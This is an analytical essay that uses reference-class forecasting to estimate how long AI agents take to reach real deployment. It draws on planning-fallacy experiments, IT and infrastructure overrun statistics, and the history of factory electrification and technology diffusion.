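# Reference-class forecasting of how fast frontier AI capabilities reach real deployment

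## What the question is and how the outside view works

Reference-class forecasting predicts how long something will take, or what it will cost, from the outcomes of similar past cases instead of from the plan for the current one. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) introduced the idea in *Intuitive Prediction*. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first practical use, by transport planners on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. AI companies now publish their own dates for when AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) will do real work. The people who set those dates know the technology closely and have a plan for improving it. Records of past projects, technologies and predictions provide another way to estimate when this will happen, and to check whether the companies' dates are systematically early.

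Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supplied one such date in January 2025. In *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that OpenAI believed the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), which dates the post to 6 January, was less cautious and opened with a prediction that agents "will" join the workforce.

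Even with the "may" restored, the claim is hard to score because whether it came true depends on which event one checks. An agent joins the workforce, in some sense, when one company gives it one routine job. OpenAI is itself a company, so use by its own engineers might count. Changing the output of companies, in the plural, requires much more.

### Four milestones

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) They argue that much confusion comes from failing to distinguish between capability existence, operational deployment and societal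 transformation. A computer scientist who predicts general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events.

For agents, internal deployment should be a separate milestone between the first two. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governance, defines it as the use of AI systems within the companies developing them. It needs its own date because a developer can use a model before there is a product, a price or a customer. It can also affect later progress. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research.

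| Milestone | What happens | What it would mean for Altman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability existence | Some AI system can do a given thing for the first time, usually inside the company that built it | An agent able to do part of a job exists, perhaps only at OpenAI |
| Internal deployment | The developer uses the system for its own work | OpenAI's staff hand the agent real tasks |
| Operational deployment | Organisations outside the developer use the system routinely, at a scale that affects their results | Customers' output changes materially |
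| Societal transformation | Productivity, labour markets or national security shift measurably | More than the claim promised |

The deployment lag is the time between a capability's existence and its operational deployment. A forecaster who reasons from how slowly ordinary firms adopt software could be about right on operational deployment but predict internal deployment years too late. A developer who watches agents at work in its own offices could predict deployment everywhere else too early. Outsiders also have little record of internal deployment to learn from. A public release exposes a system to scrutiny, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no comparable signals for governments or the public.

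Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories as evidence of how long the gaps between milestones can be. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That figure measures the time from early use to broad economic effect, so it is relevant to the last milestones in the table but of very little use for estimating the deployment lag. They also warn against assuming that historical gaps will hold for AI, because cloud services can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. These reasons vary in strength. Software can clearly be distributed fast, but sceptics of rapid change object that a user count measures sign-ups and is weak evidence of how deeply firms have built a tool into their work. The idea that AI could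 speed up its own adoption is a conjecture about systems more capable than those the historical record covers.

### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. He assembled a team of teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, the dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished textbook to the ministry. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

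Kahneman asked Fox to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been in line with everyone else's, said that about 40% of those teams had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated the present team as slightly below average. The group debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years, and by then the ministry had lost interest and nobody used it.

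The forecasts on the slips of paper were inside views, built from the details and plan of the case at hand. Fox's second answer was an outside view, built from what had happened in similar cases. His reference class was the other curriculum teams. Fox made both forecasts within minutes of each other, but as Kahneman (2007) put it in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, "there was no contact between something he knew and something he said."

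The team's inside-view forecast was too early for reasons that apply well beyond textbooks. The team extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the rest and written when its commitment was at its peak. It left no room for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that slowed the work. Nobody could have listed those in advance, and each was unlikely, but Kahneman and Tversky note that the chance of at least one such disturbance can be large. Suppose ten independent problems could each delay a plan, and each has a 10% probability. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the plan is delayed about two times in three. Adding a safety margin seldom fixes this, because people stay too close to the original date when they choose the margin.

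The story is weak evidence for the outside view. Fox's figures were one man's recollection, and Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke that should not count in the method's favour. He argues more modestly that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off.

Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a task's time and cost even when similar tasks are known to have overrun. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada and asked when they would finish it. The course coordinator recorded when each student submitted the thesis. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished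 by the date they had given as their most accurate estimate.

The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by the date they gave. The actual delays were somewhat worse than the averages show, because the averages leave out four students who had not handed in anything when the researchers stopped counting two semesters later.

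Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They judged well how their theses would compare with one another but were too optimistic overall, an error that a record of past cases can correct. Having relevant past experiences was not enough to prevent this optimism, but it disappeared in a later experiment in the same series when Buehler and colleagues told participants to connect those experiences with their prediction. When other people made the forecasts, they overestimated how long the work would take.

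### Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation

A student gains little by giving an interviewer an early date, but a company or a government department planning a railway may gain a lot. Flyvbjerg therefore distinguishes optimism bias, which is self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to get their project approved and funded. He expects optimism bias to be the main explanation for inaccurate forecasts when political and organisational pressure is low, and misrepresentation to become the main one as pressure rises.

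He also considers a more innocent explanation, that forecasters have poor data and crude models. Errors from those causes should scatter around zero and shrink as the tools improve, but the errors in the infrastructure forecasts he studied did neither.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give deliberate distortion. In 2003, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed executives' over-optimism mostly to poor judgment. Flyvbjerg (2013), replying in *Delusions of Success*, praised their account but objected that they underrated the "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started.

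A company's public date for AI agents may well reflect both sincere optimism and salesmanship. The people who set it see the technology improve week by week, and Kahneman and Tversky say that knowing a case in detail is one of the things that make people neglect the record of other cases. But Sarma and colleagues also observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and that the firms investing most in AI often have the most aggressive timelines. Shortly before the sentence about agents, Altman remarks that OpenAI had once had no idea it would need "such a crazy amount of capital". This doesn't show that he doubted what he wrote, but an outsider can't tell from a published date how much of it is belief and how much is salesmanship.

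A public forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became a target that the chip industry organised itself to meet. A company that announces a date for agents could similarly organise itself to meet it, but the date has much less influence on the customers who would have to change how they work.

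Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view avoids both optimism bias and misrepresentation because it relies on the outcomes of past cases and doesn't require forecasters to judge their own abilities. That seems right for optimism bias. It holds for misrepresentation only if whoever picks the past cases has no stake in the answer, since a motivated forecaster can manipulate a reference class as easily as a schedule.

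### How to make the forecast

Flyvbjerg gives the procedure in three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class, using credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

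None of the steps involves working out what might go wrong this time. The second step needs some care with projects that failed. The curriculum teams that finished took seven to ten years. If the 40% that gave up count as never finishing, the median outcome for all the teams is later than the finish times of five-sixths of those that finished. A reference class of only completed projects will therefore make any new project look faster than it should.

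Kahneman and Tversky put the comparison in statistical terms: move the best guess toward the average of the class, and widen the range around it. How far to move the guess depends on how well people can predict this kind of outcome at all. With ρ as the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, the rule is:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (first guess − class average)

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If ρ were zero, his impression of the book wouldn't help predict its sales, and he should forecast 4,000.

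The rule moderates guesses that are too extreme, but it does not fully correct a group of guesses that tend to err in the same direction, as schedules do. In the Waterloo study, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Using that 55.5-day average and a correlation of 0.77, the rule adjusts a prediction of 33.9 days to about 39, still more than two weeks less than the average student needed.

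Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking instead by what percentage a project will exceed its estimate. The Waterloo students' average time was 64% longer than their average prediction, so a student who predicts 34 days should plan on about 56. Forecasters call this correction an uplift. Kahneman and Tversky's own reason for changing the question bears directly on AI agents. New products in different technologies may be too different to compare by cost or launch date, but the habits that make a plan realistic or unrealistic are common to many of them.

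The range needs correcting as well as the best guess. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. They recommend taking the spread of outcomes in the reference class and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.4, information about the single case narrows the range by only about 8%. The formula also assumes bell-shaped distributions, but Flyvbjerg finds that errors in real project forecasts are not distributed that way.

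In 1977 the two psychologists described all this as suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also expected an objection that a developer of a new technology might well raise: a forecast pulled toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional result. They agreed, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. Flyvbjerg makes a similar concession about outcomes without precedent, and adds that comparable cases are harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar.

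## What records of IT projects and megaprojects show

The first reference classes that planners used came from transport. In the 70 years of cost records behind Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper, railways cost on average 44.7% more than forecast after adjusting for inflation, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more.

Forecasts of rail passenger numbers were less accurate. Actual numbers were 51.4% below forecast on average, and 84% of the forecasts missed by more than 20% either way. Road traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average, though half of those forecasts also missed by more than 20%. Errors in cost and use compound when a government compares a project's benefits with its cost. If benefits are proportional to passengers, a railway with the average error in both cost and passenger numbers delivers only about a third of the benefit per pound that its planners promised.

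Oxford Global Projects (2020) assembled a larger collection for the UK Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. The consultancy measured cost and time overruns against the estimates at the final decision to build. In the table below, an 80th percentile of 60% means that four in five projects overran by 60% or less.

| Project type | Median cost overrun | 80th percentile, cost | Share finishing late | Median schedule overrun | 80th percentile, schedule |
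|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 19% | 60% | 6 in 10 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 16% | 47% | 7 in 10 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 62% | 6 in 10 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 13% | 84% | 6 in 10 | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 0% | 50% | 5 in 10 | 0% | 58% |

Average cost overruns in this collection are 30% for rail and 28% for bridges and tunnels, both lower than in the 2006 data, and 22% for roads, which is slightly higher. The two lower figures aren't evidence that forecasters had improved, because the new averages leave out the most extreme 5% of outcomes at each end and the rail sample had grown from 46 projects to 355. IT is the only row in which the typical project finished on budget and on time.

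### IT budgets and the fat tail

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. They got data on 2,653 of the projects from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 companies that agreed to take part, out of 367 approached. Some of the 29 were consultancies or software suppliers with many clients, so their records covered projects at 872 firms.

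The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. As the researchers acknowledge, firms that keep good records and are willing to share them may well run their projects better than most. The sample also leaves out all terminated projects, because organisations seldom track how those performed. The software researcher Magne Jørgensen estimates in *How to identify risky IT projects* that 10–20% of all IT projects either never finish or finish with little or no benefit to the client.

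For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project was on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the mean ratio was 1.8, and the largest was 280, for a workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

A minority of very large overruns accounts for the gap between the median and the mean. Under a bell curve, extreme outcomes become rare so quickly that planners can more or less ignore them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large IT overruns follow a power law instead, which is one kind of fat tail. Each time the cost ratio doubles, the share of projects beyond it falls by the same factor. For projects above a threshold x0, the formula is:

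P(X above x) = (x/x0)^−(α−1)

Here X is actual cost divided by estimated cost, and α describes how fast the tail thins out, with a lower α meaning a fatter tail. For costs, the researchers estimated α at 2.3 and x0 at 2.0, so the formula covers projects that cost more than twice their estimate. It predicts that 41% of those projects (2^−1.3) cost more than four times the estimate and 12% (5^−1.3) cost more than ten times. In the real data, the share above ten times was higher than predicted.

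The paper is unclear about how many projects are in the tail. It puts them at 495, or 26.5% of the observations, but 495 is only 10.6% of the 4,677 projects in the sample. It is 26.5% of about 1,870 projects, or 40% of the sample, and Oxford Global Projects reports that four in ten IT projects went over budget. The 26.5% is therefore probably a share of the projects that went over budget. If so, about one IT project in ten costs more than twice its estimate, and a little over one in a hundred costs more than ten times its estimate.

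The average ratio in a power-law tail is x0(α−1)/(α−2), or about 8.7 here. If a tenth of projects average 8.7 times their estimates and the rest are on budget on average, the overall mean is about 1.8, which matches the data.

The same expression helps explain the paper's claim that the average IT cost overrun does not exist. As α falls towards 2, the denominator approaches zero and the average becomes infinite. When the researchers fitted the curve only to extreme cases, with cutoffs from about 7 to 19 times the estimate, α fell below 2. Any real sample still has an average, but it would tend to keep rising as the sample grew. The formula implies that only about 100 of the 4,677 projects cost more than seven times their estimate, so this is a strong claim to make from few cases.

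The worst overrun expected among n projects grows roughly as n^0.77, so with ten times as many projects it is about six times as large. A company that has run 20 IT projects has therefore probably not yet seen how large an overrun can be.

### How late the late projects are

For a question about dates, schedules matter more than budgets, but the evidence on them is thinner. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for only 962 projects. A power law fitted these too, with α at 3.3 and the threshold at 1.08, so it describes projects that finished more than 8% late. Among those projects:

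- (2/1.08)^−2.3, or about 24%, took more than twice the planned time.
- (3/1.08)^−2.3, or between 9% and 10%, took more than three times the planned time.

Delays are therefore less extreme than cost overruns. Each doubling of the ratio leaves about 20% of the projects, compared with 41% for costs.

The researchers don't publish the share of all 962 projects that were more than 8% late, so these percentages aren't enough to work out the odds for a new project. Oxford Global Projects' figures for 1,318 IT projects are closer to those odds. Half of the projects finished late, and a fifth overran by more than 58%. Under the power law, about 42% of projects that are more than 8% late should overrun by more than 58%. This is consistent with the Oxford figures if about 48% of all IT projects finish more than 8% late. In that case, about 12% of all IT projects take more than twice the planned time,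 and just under 5% take more than three times.

That estimate is rough. The consultancy's database includes Flyvbjerg's, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The figures also vary between samples. Of the 36 British IT projects with schedule data, eight in ten were late, and the median overrun was 51%.

### Interdependent parts

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that extreme overruns arise because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. To test this, they simulated a project with 300 components, a number they based on the 273 applications in use at one European bank's investment division. Each component costs one unit, so a project without problems costs 300 units. Of the 300 components, 148 have no connections to others, 150 connect to between one and five others, one connects to 25, and one connects to 75.

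In each run, the program picks one component at random and gives it an overrun of 0.1 to 280 units. The overrun passes at full size to every connected component, then to the components connected to those, until no connections remain. It cannot return to the component where it started.

If the faulty component has no connections, even the largest overrun raises the total only from 300 units to 580. If it is the component with 75 connections, a mid-sized overrun adds 140 units to each of 76 components, or 10,640 units in all. The project then costs more than 36 times its budget, even if the overrun spreads no further.

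After 5,000 runs, the largest simulated overruns fitted a power law with α = 2.5, close to the 2.3 found for real projects. The program drew individual faults evenly from across the range, so the fat tail came from the connections.

The simulation matches the real data only loosely, because its power law begins at projects costing about 29 times their budget, whereas the real one begins at twice. The researchers took the maximum fault from their own data, assumed for simplicity that faults spread at full strength, and did not test the mechanism on real projects. They also suggest that managers may be able to do little to contain overruns, since a model without managers produced similar results, but a model with so many settings chosen by hand is weak evidence for that. Still, the simulation makes it plausible that a few highly connected parts can turn an ordinary fault into a disaster.

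If so, projects made of separable parts should overrun less. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites an overview by Flyvbjerg and Gardner in which mean cost overruns range from 1% to 238% across 25 project types. The types that overrun least are indeed modular ones such as solar power. A solar farm is many copies of the same panel, so crews improve with repetition and one faulty panel doesn't hold up the others. A large dam is useless until nearly all of it is finished, and dams have an average cost overrun of 96%, according to the same review.

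Splitting software into modules does not provide the same protection if the modules still rely on each other, because the delays and errors then appear when teams test and combine them. Jørgensen's warning signs for IT projects include many interfaces with other systems, many stakeholders and substantial changes to existing work processes. His rule of thumb is that a project ten times larger has only twice the risk of failure.

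### Setting an uplift

To set an uplift, a forecaster decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, then finds the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded. The 2004 British guidance set the uplift for rail at 40% for a budget with a 50% chance of being enough, and at 57% for one with an 80% chance.

Flyvbjerg's example is Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. That made a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament and applied the official uplifts to the base cost:

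- For an even chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million.
- For an 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

By this estimate, the promoter's budget was more likely than not to be too small. Arup thought even its own figures might be low, because the uplifts were meant for estimates made at the decision to build, and the tram project was at a much earlier stage.

Later data partly support Arup's caution. Oxford Global Projects found that the median uplift for rail was 19% at every stage of planning, but the 80th percentile was 60% at the final business case and 121% at the first outline. IT costs showed a similar pattern, with a median uplift of zero at every stage and an 80th percentile of 50% at the final business case and 111% at the first outline. One explanation is that early estimates change only slightly for most projects, while a minority of projects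 have a major change in scope.

The same method works for dates. An IT project with a 12-month schedule at final approval has roughly even odds of finishing within 12 months, and a sponsor who wants to be 80% sure of meeting the deadline should allow 19 months.

Budgeting with the median uplift can be a mistake for anyone with many projects. Flyvbjerg suggests it for investors in this position, because savings on some projects will pay for overruns on others. If overruns have a fat tail, the savings are too small to cover them. The median uplift for IT is zero, but a department that ran 100 IT projects with equal budgets and had the average overrun from the 2022 study would spend 80% more than planned.

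Jørgensen uses shopping trips to illustrate the problem. Suppose a trip most often costs 50, but an occasional expensive one raises the average to 65. A hundred trips will then cost about 6,500, but someone who adds up the most likely costs will expect 5,000. A project manager who adds up the most likely duration of each task in a sequence makes the same mistake, even if each of those durations is right.

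### Tests of the method

The UK made reference-class forecasting compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at 39 British transport projects that won approval after that year, finished before 2019 and cost over $100 million. Their average cost overrun was 5%. A 2002 study for the Treasury had found an average of 38% across 50 large public projects from the previous two decades.

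Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for uncertain costs to produce a range of possible totals. The British budgets should have covered costs on 50% of projects and did so on 62%. The American budgets should have covered costs on 70% of projects but did so on only 53%.

The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the effect of the reform. The earlier study covered all kinds of large public procurement, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than other projects. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included allowances for risk. In Flyvbjerg's older data, the average road cost 20.4% more than forecast, and the official uplift for roads was 15% for a 50% chance of overrun. Adding that uplift to the older forecasts would have cut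 the average overrun to 4.7% (1.204 / 1.15), close to the 4.66% average for Park's British road projects.

Such a close match must be partly luck, because individual projects varied widely. But we would expect a close match if roads kept exceeding their base estimates as before and the uplift covered most of the excess. That would be a success for a forecasting method, which is meant to produce realistic budgets, but it would not mean that anyone had learned to build roads more cheaply.

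*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. According to Oxford Global Projects, the test used 56 construction projects and four reference classes, ranging from a whole sector to a single company. The narrowest class gave the most accurate cost forecasts, and the method outperformed the other two only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same test as using data from a single project, so the size of the test is uncertain.

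Bayram and Al-Jibouri, whose work both reviews discuss, tested the method on 420 public buildings in Turkey. They derived uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and used them to forecast the cost of the rest. The method improved on conventional estimates and did best before the design stage. Once detailed designs existed, statistical models that used them did better. The outside view therefore seems most useful when planners still know little about a project.

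Some evidence for reference-class forecasting also comes from outside construction. In a study of 399 political forecasters, summarised by Oxford Global Projects, training in probabilistic reasoning made predictions more accurate, and using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the gain.

The method has also had a conspicuous failure. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) describes Denmark's programme to replace all its railway signals. The national rail manager used reference-class forecasting to set the budget, and parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner in January 2009. In November 2015 the organisation announced that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, finance chief and programme director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years, the new management said it would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner,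 finish at least nine years late and scale back the programme's ambitions.

Themsen concludes that the method didn't produce an accurate estimate and couldn't have removed bias, because people and organisations with their own interests always produce the estimates. One case isn't enough to establish this, since a budget with an 80% chance of holding should be exceeded one time in five, and a reference-class forecast of cost doesn't guard against delays. But the case does show that a project can go badly wrong in ways that a cost overrun doesn't measure.

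Overly pessimistic forecasts can also be expensive. Cantarelli and colleagues report a study of 57 hydropower projects with World Bank finance. Reference-class forecasting screened out some loss-making dams, but it also screened out some worthwhile ones and did not improve the projects' overall economic performance.

A review of 61 articles finds substantial support for reference-class forecasting. It argues that most current criticism concerns how organisations apply the method, not its core logic. The hardest practical problem is choosing the reference class. In a study of 52 projects cited in the review, matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer past projects remained in each class.

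Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for meaningful results. That many may suffice for the middle of the distribution. But if a tenth of IT projects cost more than twice their estimates, a class of 25 will contain only about two or three of them, too few to show how bad the worst outcomes can be.

### Disputes over the cause

Peter Love and his colleagues reject the premise that biased planners are the main cause of overruns. According to a summary by Cantarelli and colleagues, Love's group attributes most overruns to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight. The group also argues that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that the experiments behind the planning fallacy mostly tested individuals, whereas teams estimate the cost of large projects. Love and colleagues call reference-class forecasting a "contingency on a contingency" because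 it can add an uplift to an estimate that already contains a reserve.

Their account fits IT better than rail. IT projects come in under budget about as often as over it, and honest errors could produce this pattern in a field where overruns can be much larger than underruns. But seven in ten railways go over budget, with a median overrun of 19%, and it is hard to explain why honest errors would so consistently underestimate costs. Love has since argued, with Ika and Pinto, that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone.

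Jørgensen describes another way for overruns to arise without optimism. Suppose several competent firms bid for a job, and some honestly overestimate the work while others underestimate it. A client who picks the cheapest bid will tend to pick a firm that has underestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. Jørgensen had 20 developers estimate and then carry out the same five tasks, and found that choosing lower estimates led to a higher risk of overrun. Projects that compete for funding go through a similar selection, so those that go ahead will tend to have estimates that are too low.

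Some overruns may also come from confusion about what an estimate means. When Jørgensen asked software professionals what they had meant by estimates they had just given, 37% said they meant the effort required if things went more or less ideally. Another 27% meant the most likely effort, and only 5% meant a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. An ideal-case estimate is likely to be too low when used as a prediction.

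Estimates are also easy to influence. In another experiment, Jørgensen gave experienced developers the same specification but told some that the customer expected the work to take 1,000 hours and others that the customer expected 50. He told both groups that the customer knew very little about the work and that they should ignore the figure. The first group's estimates averaged 555 hours and the second group's 99, compared with 456 for developers who heard no figure. None of the developers who heard a figure thought it had affected them much.

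A forecaster can use an uplift without settling these disputes, because it corrects for whatever made past estimates too low, as long as the same causes still apply. Jørgensen himself recommends reference-class forecasting for software estimates. The causes matter more when conditions change. For example, a client that stops choosing the lowest bidder may need a smaller uplift than its history implies.

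Cantarelli and colleagues warn that sponsors who expect an uplift can lower their first estimate to cancel it out. Flyvbjerg warns that contractors may spend a reserve simply because it is there. He proposes independent reviews, tight contracts and penalties for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts. He expects that without such measures, sponsors who benefit from inaccurate forecasts will have little interest in accurate ones.

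### What counts as delivery

All of these overruns compare delivery with the plan that the sponsor fixed when it decided to invest. In the data from Oxford Global Projects, the schedule runs from the sponsor's approval of the business case to the project's opening. This excludes years of delay before approval and the time users take to adopt what the project delivers. A railway that opens on schedule with half the expected passengers has no schedule overrun, and neither does an IT system that is delivered on schedule but ignored by its intended users.

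Far fewer records exist of what happened after delivery. The consultancy had cost data for 5,303 IT projects but benefit data for only 211. It compared the cash benefits forecast in the business case with those in the first year of operation, or the earliest year on record within the first five. The median project delivered the forecast benefits, but the average shortfall was 21%, and a fifth of the projects fell short by at least 85%. These figures measure only a system's benefits at one point early in its life, not how long people took to make it part of their routine work.

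## How long earlier technologies took to reach everyday use

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1919, 36 years later. Statistics on project overruns would not capture this delay, because no sponsor had set a deadline. It happened after electric power was already on sale, while thousands of factory owners decided whether the new equipment was worth having.

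### Why factories took so long to electrify

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and production stopped if the engine broke down.

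Factory owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine and left everything else alone. Electricity let a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, draw power from a dam upriver, but a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Under a later arrangement called group drive, several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Only unit drive, which put a motor on every machine, eliminated the shafts.

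*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that without shafts, factory owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also close one section for changes while the rest kept running. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

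The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of slow diffusion, and he attributed the delay mainly to old factory buildings. The owner of a sound steam-powered factory gained little by adding motors to it, and had to replace the building to gain much more. Electricity prices and wages also had to change. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms after 1914–1917, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen 50–70% relative to other prices, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Studies cited in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) attribute only a quarter to a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s to electricity.

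Damron's own records cover individual factories in North Carolina. The share of the state's textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Water-powered factories were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, which suggests that earlier investments held them back. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, who probably had less access to capital. Being near a hydropower plant made factories more likely to switch, but only within about 30 km. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that didn't. However, the state only began asking about the value of output in 1912, so the data can't show whether the earliest adopters became more productive.

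Much of the early part of the four-decade delay in electrifying factories was a wait for better motors and cheaper power. Before 1885, electric motors usually had less than one horsepower. By 1889, all the electric motors in American manufacturing had a combined capacity of little more than 15,000 horsepower, or about 0.3% of the power used to drive machinery. Steam was still cheaper for large plants in the early 1890s. Later, the main obstacle was the need to redesign factories. Measuring the delay for AI agents from the first impressive demonstration would likewise combine the time needed to make the technology better and cheaper with the time needed to reorganize work around it.

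### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comin and Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), later studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years.

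These adoption lags measure when a technology arrived in a country, which can be long before most people there used it. Since nobody recorded the first user in most countries, the researchers infer the date from the shape of the growth in use. In simplified form, their model is:

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the bend in a country's curve shows roughly when the technology arrived. The constant a reflects how heavily the country uses the technology.

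| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Lags have become shorter, with some striking exceptions. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag falls by 1.1% with each later year of invention, halving about every 62 years. In rich countries, which already had shorter lags, it halves about once a century. The abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but the paper's table includes only two such technologies, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years.

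The researchers' way of measuring lags exaggerates the trend toward shorter ones. They measure solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype, but 4G from a commercial launch in Norway. The 4G figures also count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Because the data end in 2023, they can't include a 40-year lag for a technology from 2009. Most technologies in the sample also eventually spread widely, which creates the same problem as a reference class of only completed projects.

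These estimates give little guidance when extrapolated to AI. For a technology invented in 2022, the trend for rich countries predicts a lag of about ten years. The trend for inventions since 1990 predicts about one year, but it is based on only 12 observations. ChatGPT was available in most rich countries within days of its launch in November 2022. Getting a technology into a country is no longer much of an obstacle when it is software that people can use through a browser.

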